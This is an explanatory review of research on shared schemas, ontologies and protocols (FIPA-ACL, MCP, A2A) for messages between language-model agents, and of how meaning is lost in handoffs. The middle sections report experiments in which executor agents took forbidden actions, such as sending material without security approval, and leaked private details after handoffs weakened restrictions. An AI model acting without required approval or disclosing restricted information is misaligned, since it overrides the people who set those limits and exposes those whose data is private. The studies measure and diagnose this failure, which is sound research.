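# Shared ontologies and message schemas between language-model agents, and whether they reduce miscommunication

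## What do schemas and ontologies fix in a message, and what counts as a misunderstanding?

Organisations have begun to split work among several agents that send each other requests, results and plans. An agent is a program built on a large language model that acts on a task through messages and tools, with its own instructions and its own context (the text available to it while it works). *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an everyday case in which a human resources agent processing a new hire has to coordinate with an agent that grants computer access and another that sets up payroll.

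A message between agents can fail in its form, so that the receiving software cannot process it. It can also fail in its meaning, so that the software processes it but the receiving agent does something the sender did not intend. Two tools older than language models address these problems. A schema fixes the form of a message, and an ontology fixes what its terms mean.

### The form of a message

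The simplest way for one agent to write to another is a free-text message, which uses ordinary language and has no required fields. The alternative is a structured message, whose fields and value types the designers fix in advance. Designers often write structured messages in JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs field names with values. The schema is a machine-checkable description of which fields a message has and which values they may take. An ordinary program can check each message against the schema before the receiving agent gets it, and reject any that lacks a required field or holds the wrong kind of value. This check needs no language model and always gives the same result for the same message.

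Some fields accept only terms from a closed list, known as a controlled vocabulary, such as the three-letter currency codes of the international standard ISO 4217 (EUR and USD, for example). OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* describes the messages that ChatGPT and an online shop exchange when a user buys something. It requires amounts of money to be integers and the status of a checkout to be one of four terms: not ready for payment, ready for payment, completed or canceled. Most agent protocols, which are standards that also govern how messages travel, include schemas of this sort.

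### What an ontology adds

An ontology is an explicit account of the concepts in a domain, their definitions and their relations. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) calls it "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". Gruber used "conceptualization" to mean the simplified view of the world behind a program, made up of the objects assumed to exist and the relations among them. An ontology defines each term in ordinary language for people and, where possible, in machine-readable logical axioms that limit how the term may be interpreted.

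One of Gruber's examples shows how an ontology differs from a schema. Suppose that engineering programs have to exchange physical quantities such as "3 meters". A first draft of the ontology defines a quantity as a number in a particular storage format plus a unit from a list of seven. Gruber then removes both restrictions, because the storage format concerns computers rather than lengths, and a length stays the same whatever units are on the list. A schema consists of precisely such restrictions, since it specifies how a value is written, while an ontology specifies what the value represents.

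An agent can be given a written definition and still not follow it. In Gruber's terms, an agent commits to an ontology when its observable actions are consistent with the ontology's definitions. For example, if the ontology defines "price" as excluding tax, an agent that commits to it adds tax when it writes an invoice. The test for this ontological commitment is to make assertions to the agent, query it and observe what it does, without looking inside it. This suits language models, whose inner workings are still hard to inspect, and it gives words like "mean" and "understand" a usable sense without assuming that the software has a human mind.

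In Gruber's account, commitment to an ontology guarantees consistency but not completeness. Two agents can share a vocabulary while each knows things the other does not, and neither has to be able to answer every question the vocabulary allows. Gruber also advises designers to define only the terms the communication needs and to make as few claims about the world as possible. This is sensible, but it requires designers to guess beforehand which distinctions will matter.

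### One order, three checks

A buyer's agent might send a supplier's agent an order containing "price: 100, currency: EUR". The schema requires a number in the price field and an ISO code in the currency field, so the message passes and neither agent receives an error message. But the buyer's agent means 100 euros before tax, and the supplier's agent takes the price to include tax. At a 20 percent tax rate, the buyer's agent expects to pay 120 euros per item, while the supplier's agent invoices 100, of which only 83.33 is revenue.

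Small changes to the order show what each kind of check can catch.

| Order as sent | Type check | Controlled vocabulary | Written definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| price: "one hundred", currency: EUR | rejects it | not reached | not reached |
| price: 100, currency: "euros" | passes it | rejects it | not reached |
| price: 100, currency: EUR, with tax read two ways | passes it | passes it | shows which reading is wrong, without stopping the message |

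The sample messages in OpenAI's specification contain errors at each of these levels. One sample gives a tax total as "0.30" in quotation marks, which a type check catches because the rules require an integer, not text. The unit is also wrong. Amounts in the specification are in cents, and the same tax appears as 30 a few lines earlier, so a lenient program that converted the text to a number would have charged three tenths of a cent. The same sample has the status "in_progress", which the controlled vocabulary catches because it is not one of the four permitted terms. Another sample shows a subtotal of 0 for an item with a base amount of 300 and no discount. Zero is a valid integer, so only a reader or program that applies the written rule (subtotal equals base amount minus discount) will notice the error.

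A definition can address the tax problem. Peppol, a set of international specifications for electronic orders and invoices, defines *cbc:PriceAmount* in an invoice as the price of an item "exclusive of VAT" and after any discount. The supplier's agent in the example is wrong under that definition, and anyone can confirm this by comparing its invoice with the definition. But the message looks identical under both readings, so the definition works only if the receiving agent acts on it. Definitions can also be badly written. For orders, Peppol defines *cbc:PriceAmount* as a net price that includes "all allowances, charges and taxes" but excludes "TAX". A human accountant will work out what the drafters wanted, but it is less clear what an agent will do.

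A definition may also specify one distinction and leave out another. In UCP's *Checkout Capability*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol for purchases through software agents, a price is an amount in the currency's smallest unit for one whole unit of the goods, for example per kilogram. The definition does not mention tax, which appears as a separate entry among the totals, so a receiver has to infer from that entry whether the price includes it. The same document is very strict about units of quantity. In its example, a supplier sells fasteners by the kilogram, but the buyer's side believes they are sold by the pound and orders "275", meaning 2.75 pounds. Read as kilograms, that would be more than twice the intended amount. The buyer's side may therefore state the unit it assumes, and the supplier must compare it with its own. If the units differ, the supplier either converts the order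 to 1.25 kilograms and attaches a warning, or rejects the change. Neither party may convert silently.

A schema can also have a field for whether a price includes tax. The web vocabulary Schema.org has one for value-added tax, *valueAddedTaxIncluded*, which draws on Martin Hepp's GoodRelations vocabulary for online commerce. Peppol's *Tax inclusive pricing* is a similar indicator for electronic documents in the United Arab Emirates, but it is optional, and a message that omits it is still ambiguous about whether prices include tax.

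*A Lightweight Ontology Approach to Scalable Interoperability* (Zhu and Madnick, 2006) uses a constructed case to show how fast such hidden assumptions multiply. Thirty vendors in ten countries quote prices in exactly the same schema: product, price, date. One vendor means US dollars with taxes and shipping included, another means dollars without them, a third means thousands of Korean won, and so on. If every vendor has its own convention, a program needs 30 × 29 = 870 conversions to let each vendor read all the others' quotes. Zhu and Madnick keep a single concept of price and attach three facts to it: the currency, the scale (ones, thousands or millions) and the kind of price, meaning with or without taxes and shipping. Eight conversion rules are then enough, because a program can chain them. The vendors can keep using different kinds of price as long as they declare which kind they use.

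### Four ways for a message to fail

A malformed message is one that breaks its schema or that the receiving software cannot parse. Checking a message against the schema detects this format error reliably, provided the schema includes the relevant rule. It is also the easiest failure to repair, since the sender is notified at once and can try again.

In a wrong-referent error, the receiver picks out a different thing from the one the sender meant. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the request "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts, but most agent protocols deliver and parse the request with no built-in step for asking. A schema that accepts only airport codes makes the sender choose one, but a valid code for the wrong city still passes. The meaning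 of a code can also change. *Addressing the Challenges of Aggregational and Temporal Ontological Heterogeneity* (Madnick and Zhu, 2005) cites the stock-market symbol "C", which stood for the car maker Chrysler until its merger with Daimler-Benz and, from December 1998, for the bank Citigroup. Sometimes the name is clear but what it includes is not. The number of people who work at MIT, for example, depends on whether one counts its Lincoln Laboratory, which has a budget about as large as that of the rest of the institute.

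In a case of wrong sense, sender and receiver refer to the same thing but attach different concepts to the term that describes it. Madnick and Zhu looked up DaimlerChrysler's price-earnings ratio in four financial sources within minutes and got 5.57, 7.46, 11.6 and 19.19. All four figures were correct, but the sources counted different earnings: the last quarter, the last twelve months, the last fiscal year, or three past quarters plus an estimate. A trader who consulted the source with the highest figure one day and the source with the lowest the next might think the share had become a bargain. No schema detects this, since each figure is a well-formed number. The glossaries on some of the sites helped little, because they defined the ratio as the share price divided by earnings without specifying which earnings.

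The remaining failure is omitting a needed fact. Reid and colleagues give the example "set the counter", which does not specify which counter or what value, and warn that a language-model agent may invent the missing details where a person would ask. A schema detects an omission only if someone foresaw it and made the field mandatory. Peppol, for example, treats a missing price on an invoice line as a fatal error but accepts an order without a price, because the parties may have fixed the price in a contract or catalogue.

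The last three failures produce meaning errors, which are well-formed messages that the receiver understands differently from the sender. An error can fall under more than one of the three. For example, the order for 100 euros can be described as a wrong sense of "price" or as a missing fact about tax, and the choice mostly affects the repair. A better definition addresses the wrong sense, while a new mandatory field addresses the missing fact. Schema validation can then confirm that the sender filled in the field, but not that the value is correct.

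Mistakes of fact are different from misunderstandings. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500, so the purchasing agent orders material for 105,000. The purchasing agent understood the false report correctly, and schemas and ontologies are not meant to prevent false reports.

Errors of meaning can also go unnoticed for a long time, which weakens any test that relies on behaviour. If one agent reads "price: 100" as including tax and another reads it as excluding tax, their invoices will match until an order includes a taxed item. Madnick and Zhu describe a researcher who requests emissions data for "Yugoslavia" and means the territory, while the database uses the name for the state. The query worked until the state broke up in 1991, because the two had coincided until then.

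### The substation

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a meaning error between agents. During a large power outage in a city, one agent manages the electrical grid and another writes public announcements. The grid agent stabilises a critical substation and reports, "Substation 7 is now stable." In its engineering vocabulary, this means that the substation is within its technical limits and no longer at risk of a cascading failure, but is still fragile and not ready for a full load. The communications agent works from crisis message templates in which "stable" means "fixed", so it tells residents that their power is back and they can use it normally. Thousands of appliances turn on at once, the substation overloads, and a second, worse blackout follows.

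A structured message would not have prevented this. "Substation: 7, status: stable" is well-formed, and it would also be valid under a controlled vocabulary that included "stable". A shared definition, such as "within operating limits, not cleared for full load", would have contradicted the announcement, but it would have helped only if the communications agent had it in context and acted on it. A mandatory field for the load the substation can carry might have been safer still, but somebody would have had to think of it before the outage.

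Whether these measures help in practice is an empirical question with two parts. The first is whether fixing the form of messages reduces errors compared with free text. The second is whether also fixing their meaning, through shared definitions, reduces errors further. There are reasons to doubt both benefits. Language models can read loose prose that earlier software could not, so a strict format may help less than it once did. Models can also misread or ignore a definition written in ordinary language, as they can any other text. Experiments on either question need to count format errors and meaning errors separately, because a schema check removes most format errors almost by construction, and the total can fall while the number of misunderstandings stays the same.

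## How is meaning lost when agents pass work on in plain language?

Published estimates of the share of agent-system failures caused by communication problems range from under 3 percent to over 90 percent, mostly because researchers chose to count different things.

### How often communication is to blame

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which later papers often reuse. It sorts failures into 14 modes, based on the records of 1,642 runs in seven agent frameworks. One group of modes, "inter-agent misalignment", accounts for 32.3 percent of the labelled failures. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built on MAST, explains this as agents failing to track, interpret or respond to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions. The term does not refer here to alignment with human values.

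The group covers more than miscommunication. In its most common failure mode, which accounts for 13.2 percent of all labelled failures, an agent's actions contradict its own stated reasoning, and this can happen without a second agent. In another 7.4 percent, an agent drifts off its task, and in 2.2 percent, a conversation restarts for no good reason. Three modes directly concern messages: failing to ask for clarification (6.8 percent), ignoring another agent's input (1.9 percent) and withholding information (0.8 percent). Together they make up 9.5 percent of all labelled failures, and even some of these are not errors of meaning, since an agent can ignore a message it understood.

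Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They collected 22,848 closed issues (problem reports and requests that people file on the code-hosting site GitHub) from 21 projects, and kept the 944 that concerned interactions between agents. They assigned each issue to one category and put 2.6 percent, or about 25 issues, under "Communication Issue". But they counted failures of coordination and handoff (62 issues) under orchestration, and lost context (42) and inconsistent shared state (36) under memory. Adding these brings the share to about 17 percent. In their opening example, a manager agent passes a structured value where the schema expects text. They class this as an orchestration issue, although it is a format error in a message between agents.

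The two figures also count different events. Cemri and colleagues classify what went wrong in failed runs, including mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. An issue exists only if someone noticed a problem, attributed it to the software and reported it. Issues therefore probably overrepresent format errors, which the software flags at once, relative to meaning errors, which can go unnoticed. Also, 13.2 percent of the 944 issues are requests for new features, which are not failures and lower the share of every other category.

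The highest figures come from debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers over several rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed debates and allowed more than one error label for each. They found failures to recover from a mistake in 94.9 percent and faulty consensus, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4 percent. These are mostly failures of group reasoning. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2 percent also contained at least one error, so the presence of an error explains little by itself. Mismatched interpretations were among the easier errors to correct during the discussion, but in a handoff the agent taking over often gets a single text and has nobody to ask.

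### Requirements that turn into advice

A handoff can mention a problem and still lose the requirement to do something about it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this in 1,296 episodes of invented office work. In one task, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security team has not approved it. A reviewer agent that sees the full policy identifies the obstacle, and a second model call writes the handoff. An executor agent sees the handoff but not the policy, and picks an action from a fixed list. The researchers kept only episodes in which the reviewer had identified the obstacle correctly, so any mistake came from the handoff or the executor. In the vendor task, the handoff still mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, and the executor asks to send the summary.

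When the handoff kept the obstacle unchanged, no executor chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the open approval for the next agent to sort out, 76.7 percent of handoffs no longer presented the obstacle as binding, and 60.8 percent of executors chose a forbidden action. Summarising over several steps damaged more handoffs (97.2 percent) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9 percent), so a safe outcome is weak evidence that the message arrived intact.

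Sun and colleagues divide each obstacle into four parts: the order to stop, the condition that is still unmet, the owner (the person or office that can resolve it), and the fallback in the meantime. Repeated summarising lost or weakened the mention of the owner in 88.9 percent of handoffs, the order to stop in 86.1 percent, the condition in 73.6 percent and the fallback in 54.2 percent. The figure for the owner is shaky, because a panel of five model judges agreed with the automatic scoring of that part only 65 percent of the time. The ranking was also different in single-step rewrites, where the order to stop survived best and the fallback suffered most.

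One condition summarised the task but preserved the schema for the obstacle. It damaged 27.8 percent of handoffs and produced no forbidden actions. The schema may explain this result, but so may the wording and the number of steps, which also differed between the summarising conditions. Fields alone were clearly not enough to prevent damage, since even the worst handoffs had status fields and a field for the recommended action.

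The repair experiments give clearer evidence. They used 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, and ran each one twice. Without repair, executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent of runs and recognised the obstacle in 6.2 percent. With all four parts added back, they recognised it in 99.2 percent and never chose a forbidden action. Leaving out only the stop label raised forbidden actions to 7.0 percent, while leaving out any other single part had no such effect. In a related test with freshly written handoffs, adding only the stop label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, while stating only the unmet condition reduced them to 73.4 percent.

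Part of this result follows from the set-up. The executor was instructed to treat an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as optional, so the label already had an agreed meaning. Results also depended heavily on the model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in its reasoning mode did so in 58.3 percent of episodes. Instructing the receiving agent to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 percent without any change to the handoffs, but the handoff remains damaged for any other agent that later relies on it.

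### Facts that outlast the rules on their use

Restrictions on who may learn something are also easily lost. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 short scenarios that mix facts the next agent needs with private details and remarks on how to treat them. One language model wrote a handoff for each scenario, and another scored how well each fact and remark survived, from 1 (preserved) to 0 (absent). With no tight limit on length, both survived well. When the handoff had to fit into 25 words, the facts stayed above 0.97 with all three main models, but the remarks fell from 0.95 to 0.69 with GPT-5-mini, from 0.88 to 0.58 with DeepSeek-R1-32B and from 0.92 to 0.56 with Qwen3-32B. The original exchanges averaged only 29 words, so restrictions can be lost even from short conversations.

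The kinds of remark differed widely in how well they survived the 25-word limit:

| Kind of remark | Example | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure caveat | "do not include in the final report" | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Audience limit | "for the coordinator only" | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hedge | "not confirmed" | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Ownership | "Alex told me this privately" | 0.29 | 0.08 |

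Notes on where information came from disappeared first, then notes on how certain it was. Losing a hedge can directly change the meaning, because the next agent will read a guess as a fact.

Wang and colleagues also compared formats without the 25-word limit. Free text scored 0.98 with GPT-5-mini, 0.78 with DeepSeek and 0.94 with Qwen. A schema with separate fields for facts and remarks scored 0.94, 0.83 and 0.85, so it helped with DeepSeek but hurt with the other two. A simple template with fixed sections did at least as well as free text with all three. Nobody tested the schema under the 25-word limit, where the losses are largest and a reserved field might have helped most.

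Explicit wording made a much bigger difference. In another test, the handoff always contained the private detail, and only the restriction varied. GPT-5-mini revealed the detail in 44 of 48 outputs with no restriction, 35 with advice to "use discretion", 6 with a request to consider not disclosing the detail, and 2 with an instruction not to disclose it.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the sentence with a field that listed the permitted audiences for each fact. Leaks fell to 0 of 48 with GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek and to 4 of 48 with Qwen. They conclude that agents should pass on boundaries as typed fields, but a plain order had already prevented nearly all leaks, so the field could add little. They had filled in the field from their own answer key. When they inverted the entries, GPT-5-mini again leaked in 44 of 48 cases, although the messages were as well-formed as before. An agent that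 fills in the field from a conversation will make some mistakes, and with 30 percent of the audience labels wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 cases and DeepSeek in 15.

### Rules that nobody has worked out yet

In both of these experiments, someone had stated the rule before the handoff. Agents on long projects also have to pass on things they are still working out. To study this, Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules (*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, 2026). In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show the correct settings for the dials. One round is too short to learn the rules, but a player who receives the designer's 300-character description of them nearly always does well.

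Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played one round, starting from a note of at most 300 characters written by its predecessor. All six models did worse in the chain, losing between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from experience. After eight rounds, most chains performed about as well as the single agent had after four.

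Two further chains show where the loss arises. In one, the players still received only 300 characters, but whoever wrote the note could read the record of all earlier rounds. In the other, each new player received the whole record and no note. On the ten games where the model GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the average scores out of 5 were:

- 1.65 for the ordinary chain
- 3.47 when the writer of each note could read the full record
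- 4.29 when the players received the full record
- 4.24 for the single agent

Replacing the agent therefore caused no measurable loss. Fitting the record into 300 characters lost 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lost another 1.82. Selecting the ten worst games exaggerates the effect, but it remains across all 56, where access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

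The notes lost observations whose importance the writer could not yet see, so no later agent could combine them with its own. Once a note stated a rule correctly, the next note kept it 89 percent of the time, and no particular kind of rule was especially likely to go missing. In the difficult games, 65 percent of the text in the notes described events in a single round, and only 16 percent stated true general rules.

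Structured notes did not solve this problem. When Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open, the chain scored 1.57, against 1.65 with ordinary notes. At 600 characters, the ledger scored 1.95, against 2.48 for ordinary notes. Lengthening ordinary notes to 1,500 characters helped much more, raising the score to 3.83. Fields can help a writer remember to include what it knows, but these writers did not know the rule yet.

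KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, compared free-form and structured notes on more realistic work. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software repair tasks and had a second agent take over the half-finished code. The second agent received the code alone or with one of three additions: the first agent's complete log, free-form notes, or structured notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

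| Second agent | Code only | Complete log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 50.8 |
| Gemma | 42.5 | 49.2 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| Devstral | 34.3 | 49.2 | 43.6 | 44.8 |

The two kinds of notes led to prompts of nearly the same length, and their results never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points, which is too little to tell them apart with 181 runs each. Both reduced the second agent's median number of steps by 20 to 46 percent. KC and Budathoki did not measure which details the notes left out. The complete log gave the best results with every model, but it made the opening prompt almost nine times as long. As in Liu's games, access to the original record mattered more than the format of the summary.

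### Is plain language a lossy code?

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, offer a more general explanation, which attributes the loss to language itself. A language model works internally with vectors, long lists of numbers that can vary continuously, while a message is a sequence of items from a finite vocabulary. Many different internal states lead to the same message, so the receiving agent can only estimate the sender's state, and its estimate will almost always contain some error. Zhou and colleagues sum the squared errors over successive messages, and argue that the errors accumulate until the agents' behaviour diverges. They suggest training a new kind of model that supports coordination from the start.

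A message leaves out part of a model's internal state, but the argument holds only if the missing part matters. A supplier's agent can correctly fill an order for three items without reproducing the buyer's vectors. Agents in very different internal states can also pass Gruber's behavioural test for commitment to the same definitions. If the agents run on different models, it is unclear how to compare their vectors at all. The accumulating error is also less worrying than it sounds. It is a sum of squares, which can never fall as messages are added, and it leaves out clarifying questions and other ways of correcting a mistake.

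Liu's results are evidence against a large loss from text itself. The agents that received the full record got only text, without their predecessors' reasoning or internal states, and did about as well as the agent that had played every round, though the margins of error were wide. This is not very surprising, because a language model computes its internal state from its context, so a second copy of the same model can compute the same state from the same text. The large losses in the handoff experiments arose when an agent passed on a short summary instead of the full record.

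Even if plain language loses a great deal, a schema does not necessarily lose less, because a structured message is also a sequence of items from the same vocabulary. An agent that may write anything can also write any message the schema permits, so the best possible free-text code is at least as good as the best possible structured one. A status field with four permitted values, for instance, can distinguish at most four situations. Zhou and colleagues include function calling, a structured format for using tools, among the measures that do not avoid the loss. Taken on its own, their argument counts against schemas at least as much as against prose.

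Agents do not use the best possible code, so a schema might still help. If a message has a mandatory field for whether the next agent may proceed, the sender has to state clearly what a summary can leave vague. The stop label in Sun and colleagues' experiment did this, with the help of instructions to the receiver about what the label required. But distinctions that have no field may get lost more easily than in free text. To find out whether a schema helps overall, researchers have to compare structured and free-text messages of similar length, written from the same source material.

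## What do agent communication standards specify, from KQML to A2A?

Computer scientists designed common languages for software agents long before any program could read prose reliably. Those early standards gave each message a field for naming its ontology. Most protocols that language-model agents use today have no such field. They standardize the message envelope and leave the content to ordinary language or to schemas that individual developers write.

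### Messages as acts

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) dates from the early 1990s. It centers on the performative, a word that marks the kind of act a message performs, such as *ask* or *tell*. The idea comes from speech-act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats utterances as actions, such as promising or ordering. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA-ACL) then took up the approach. Its performatives include *inform*, *request* and *propose*.

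Suppose a supplier's agent tells a buyer's agent that a pump costs 100 euros. In FIPA-ACL, the message could have these fields:

| Field | Value | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| performative | inform | the act: the sender states that something is true |
| sender | supplier-agent | who sends the message |
| receiver | buyer-agent | who should get it |
| content | ((price pump-7 100 EUR)) | the statement itself |
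| language | fipa-sl | the content language, meaning the notation of the statement |
| ontology | metal-trade | the vocabulary in which "price" has its meaning |
| conversation-id | order-17 | the exchange to which the message belongs |

Because the act has its own field, a program can sort messages or prepare a reply without reading the content. The content language here is SL, a logical notation with a strict grammar, so a parser can reject a malformed statement. The ontology field holds only a name. If the buyer's agent uses an ontology called "procurement", in which prices include tax, it can detect that the names differ, but nothing in the message helps it convert the price. FIPA drafted a separate service for translating between ontologies, but it never got beyond experimental status.

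FIPA also gave each performative a formal definition. For example, an agent may use *inform* only if it believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it. Nobody outside the agent can check whether it meets these conditions. Gruber's test for commitment to an ontology is more practical because it depends only on what an agent does.

### Why the early standards did not spread

Yuan and colleagues attribute the limited adoption of KQML and FIPA-ACL to their dependence on handcrafted ontologies, which were too rigid for open-ended settings. They explain the limited adoption of OWL-S, an ontology for describing what a web service does, needs and changes so that software could find and combine services, in a similar way. They say OWL-S was complex, its ontologies took a lot of work to maintain, and it fitted poorly with the interfaces web programmers were using. In *A Layered Protocol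 Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) argue that FIPA-ACL's formal ontologies were a heavy burden and that its ontology field was merely a label.

The effort of maintaining an ontology is a convincing explanation. Whenever a supplier invents a new kind of discount, somebody has to define it in logic, and every trading partner has to install the definition. Programs of that period made this worse because they could do nothing with a term outside their ontology. Both problems may be smaller now, since a language model can draft definitions and can often handle an unfamiliar word.

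Weak commercial support is another possible cause, and the newer Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has had far more support. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google released the protocol in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The founding organisations were Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, and more than 150 organisations now support the protocol. But A2A also did away with formal ontologies and appeared when models could already read prose, so its success does not show which of the three obstacles held FIPA-ACL back.

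### Schemas for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools such as databases and weather services. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The server, the program that offers a tool, publishes the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. If the server also publishes a schema for the results, its results must conform to it, and the client, on the agent's side, should check that they do.

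Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) contains two sample weather tools. One returns a line of text with the temperature "72°F". The other has a schema in which the temperature is a number, and the unit appears only in the field's description, "Temperature in celsius". If a server wrote 40 for 40°F, the output would pass schema validation, and the agent might read it as 40°C and warn its user of a heatwave. The developer could have prevented this with a mandatory unit field, which the protocol allows but does not require.

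Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol tool schemas may use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, the usual schema language for JSON (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A developer can therefore write a rule that any message with a price must also have a tax field. Standard JSON Schema still cannot do arithmetic across fields, so it would not catch an error like the wrong subtotal in OpenAI's sample checkout.

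Even tool names have a fixed meaning only within one server. Two servers may both offer a tool named "search", which creates the same wrong-referent problem as with airports. Model Context Protocol advises clients to tell such tools apart, for example by adding a prefix.

### One A2A request from start to finish

MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare reports that the A2A project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client cannot see its tools, memory or plan. The client learns about the remote agent only from messages and from the description it publishes of itself.

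That description is the Agent Card, a JSON file at a fixed web address. It lists the agent's skills, each with an identifier, a name, keywords and a free-text description. In version 1.0 of the specification, a skill defines its inputs and outputs only by media type, such as plain text or JSON, with no schema for their contents, although Yuan and colleagues write that the card gives clear input and output definitions for each capability. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". Other agents read these entries to decide where to send work, so Ghumare compares the example requests in them to product copy.

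In a worked example in the A2A specification, a client sends the text "Book me a flight". The message must have an identifier, a role (client or remote agent) and at least one part, which can be text, a file or JSON. Unlike a FIPA message, it has no performative, so only the text shows whether the client is giving an order or asking what the agent can do.

The remote agent opens a task, sets its state to "input required" and asks where the user would like to fly from and to. The client answers that the flight is from San Francisco to New York, and attaches the task's identifier so that the answer reaches the right task. The example ends there, although the agent still doesn't know the date or which of New York's several airports to use. The protocol permits it to ask again or to guess.

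To finish, the agent would set the state to "completed" and attach an artifact, which is A2A's term for a result. The state comes from a closed list of nine, and in another example a server rejects the unlisted state "running". But "completed" reflects the remote agent's own judgement, so an agent that had booked a flight to the wrong airport would report the same state.

| Step | What software can check | What depends on free text |
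|---|---|---|
| Capability description | required fields, media types | which bookings the agent can handle |
| Request | identifier, role, at least one part | the whole order |
| Clarification | task identifier, state | what is missing, and whether the answer supplies it |
| Result | final state, presence of an artifact | whether this is the flight the user wanted |

A2A does allow more structure. In one example, a client asks for a list of support tickets and attaches a schema for the answer. But the client puts the schema in a general-purpose metadata field, and the remote agent is not required to follow it. The agent returns its JSON inside a text part.

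Developers can also write extensions, which add typed fields with a published definition, so an extension could refer to an ontology. One sample request, "Find restaurants near me", uses a location extension to supply the latitude and longitude. Under A2A, a remote agent that does not support the requested version of an extension should ignore the extension and continue, unless its card marks the extension as required. An agent that ignored the location extension would have to guess the user's location.

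### ANP and NLIP

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is closer to the older approach. According to Yuan and colleagues, an ANP agent publishes a description that lists the actions other agents can call, the schemas for inputs and outputs, and the rules on when a human must give permission. The description uses JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which a field name can link to a web address that identifies the concept. Two agents that link "price" to the same address at least refer to the same definition. If they link it to different addresses, they have the same problem as two FIPA agents with differently named ontologies.

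By contrast, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) provides a common envelope for exchanges in natural language. Ecma International, a standards body, published the NLIP standards in December 2025. Fleming and colleagues group NLIP with MCP and A2A as protocols that standardise the envelope but do not manage the meaning of the content.

Sander and colleagues classified nine actively maintained protocols and found that every agent-to-agent protocol among them mixes types of content. Two let agents negotiate a schema at runtime, which moves part of the designers' work to the agents.

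### How to make a model follow a schema

A protocol can require messages to take a certain form, but a language model still has to produce them. The simplest method is prompting, in which the developer puts the schema into the model's context and asks for a message that fits it. Capable models usually produce one, but prompting doesn't guarantee it.

A second method adds validation and retries. A program checks the message, and if the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) follows this pattern by requiring servers to validate all tool inputs and recommending that clients pass errors, such as a wrong date format, back to the model. In a sample error, the model learns that a departure date must be in the future and that the current date is 08/08/2025. That date reads the same in American and European order, but the next day's date would be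 ambiguous in the same format.

Retries can also hide missing information. If the validator reports a missing airport code, the model can pass the check with any valid code, even if the user never named an airport. The second message then looks better than the first, although only the first showed that a fact was missing.

The strictest method is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, a separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a message that the schema's grammar accepts. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens and *p(t)* the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability of a permitted token is

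*p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u)*, where the sum covers every token *u* in *A*.

A model that works this way cannot produce output that violates the grammar, but a length limit can still cut a message off, and many implementations support only part of JSON Schema.

The formula implies that constrained decoding can turn a detectable format error into an error of meaning that software cannot detect. Suppose a currency field permits only EUR and USD, and each currency code is one token. A model writing an order in British pounds assigns a probability of 0.90 to GBP, 0.08 to USD and 0.02 to EUR. The program blocks GBP, which leaves USD with 0.80 and EUR with 0.20, so the message is certain to pass validation with the wrong currency. Under plain validation, GBP would have failed the check, and somebody might have noticed that the schema lacked a currency. Adding "other" to the permitted values would help,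 but only if the designers think of it.

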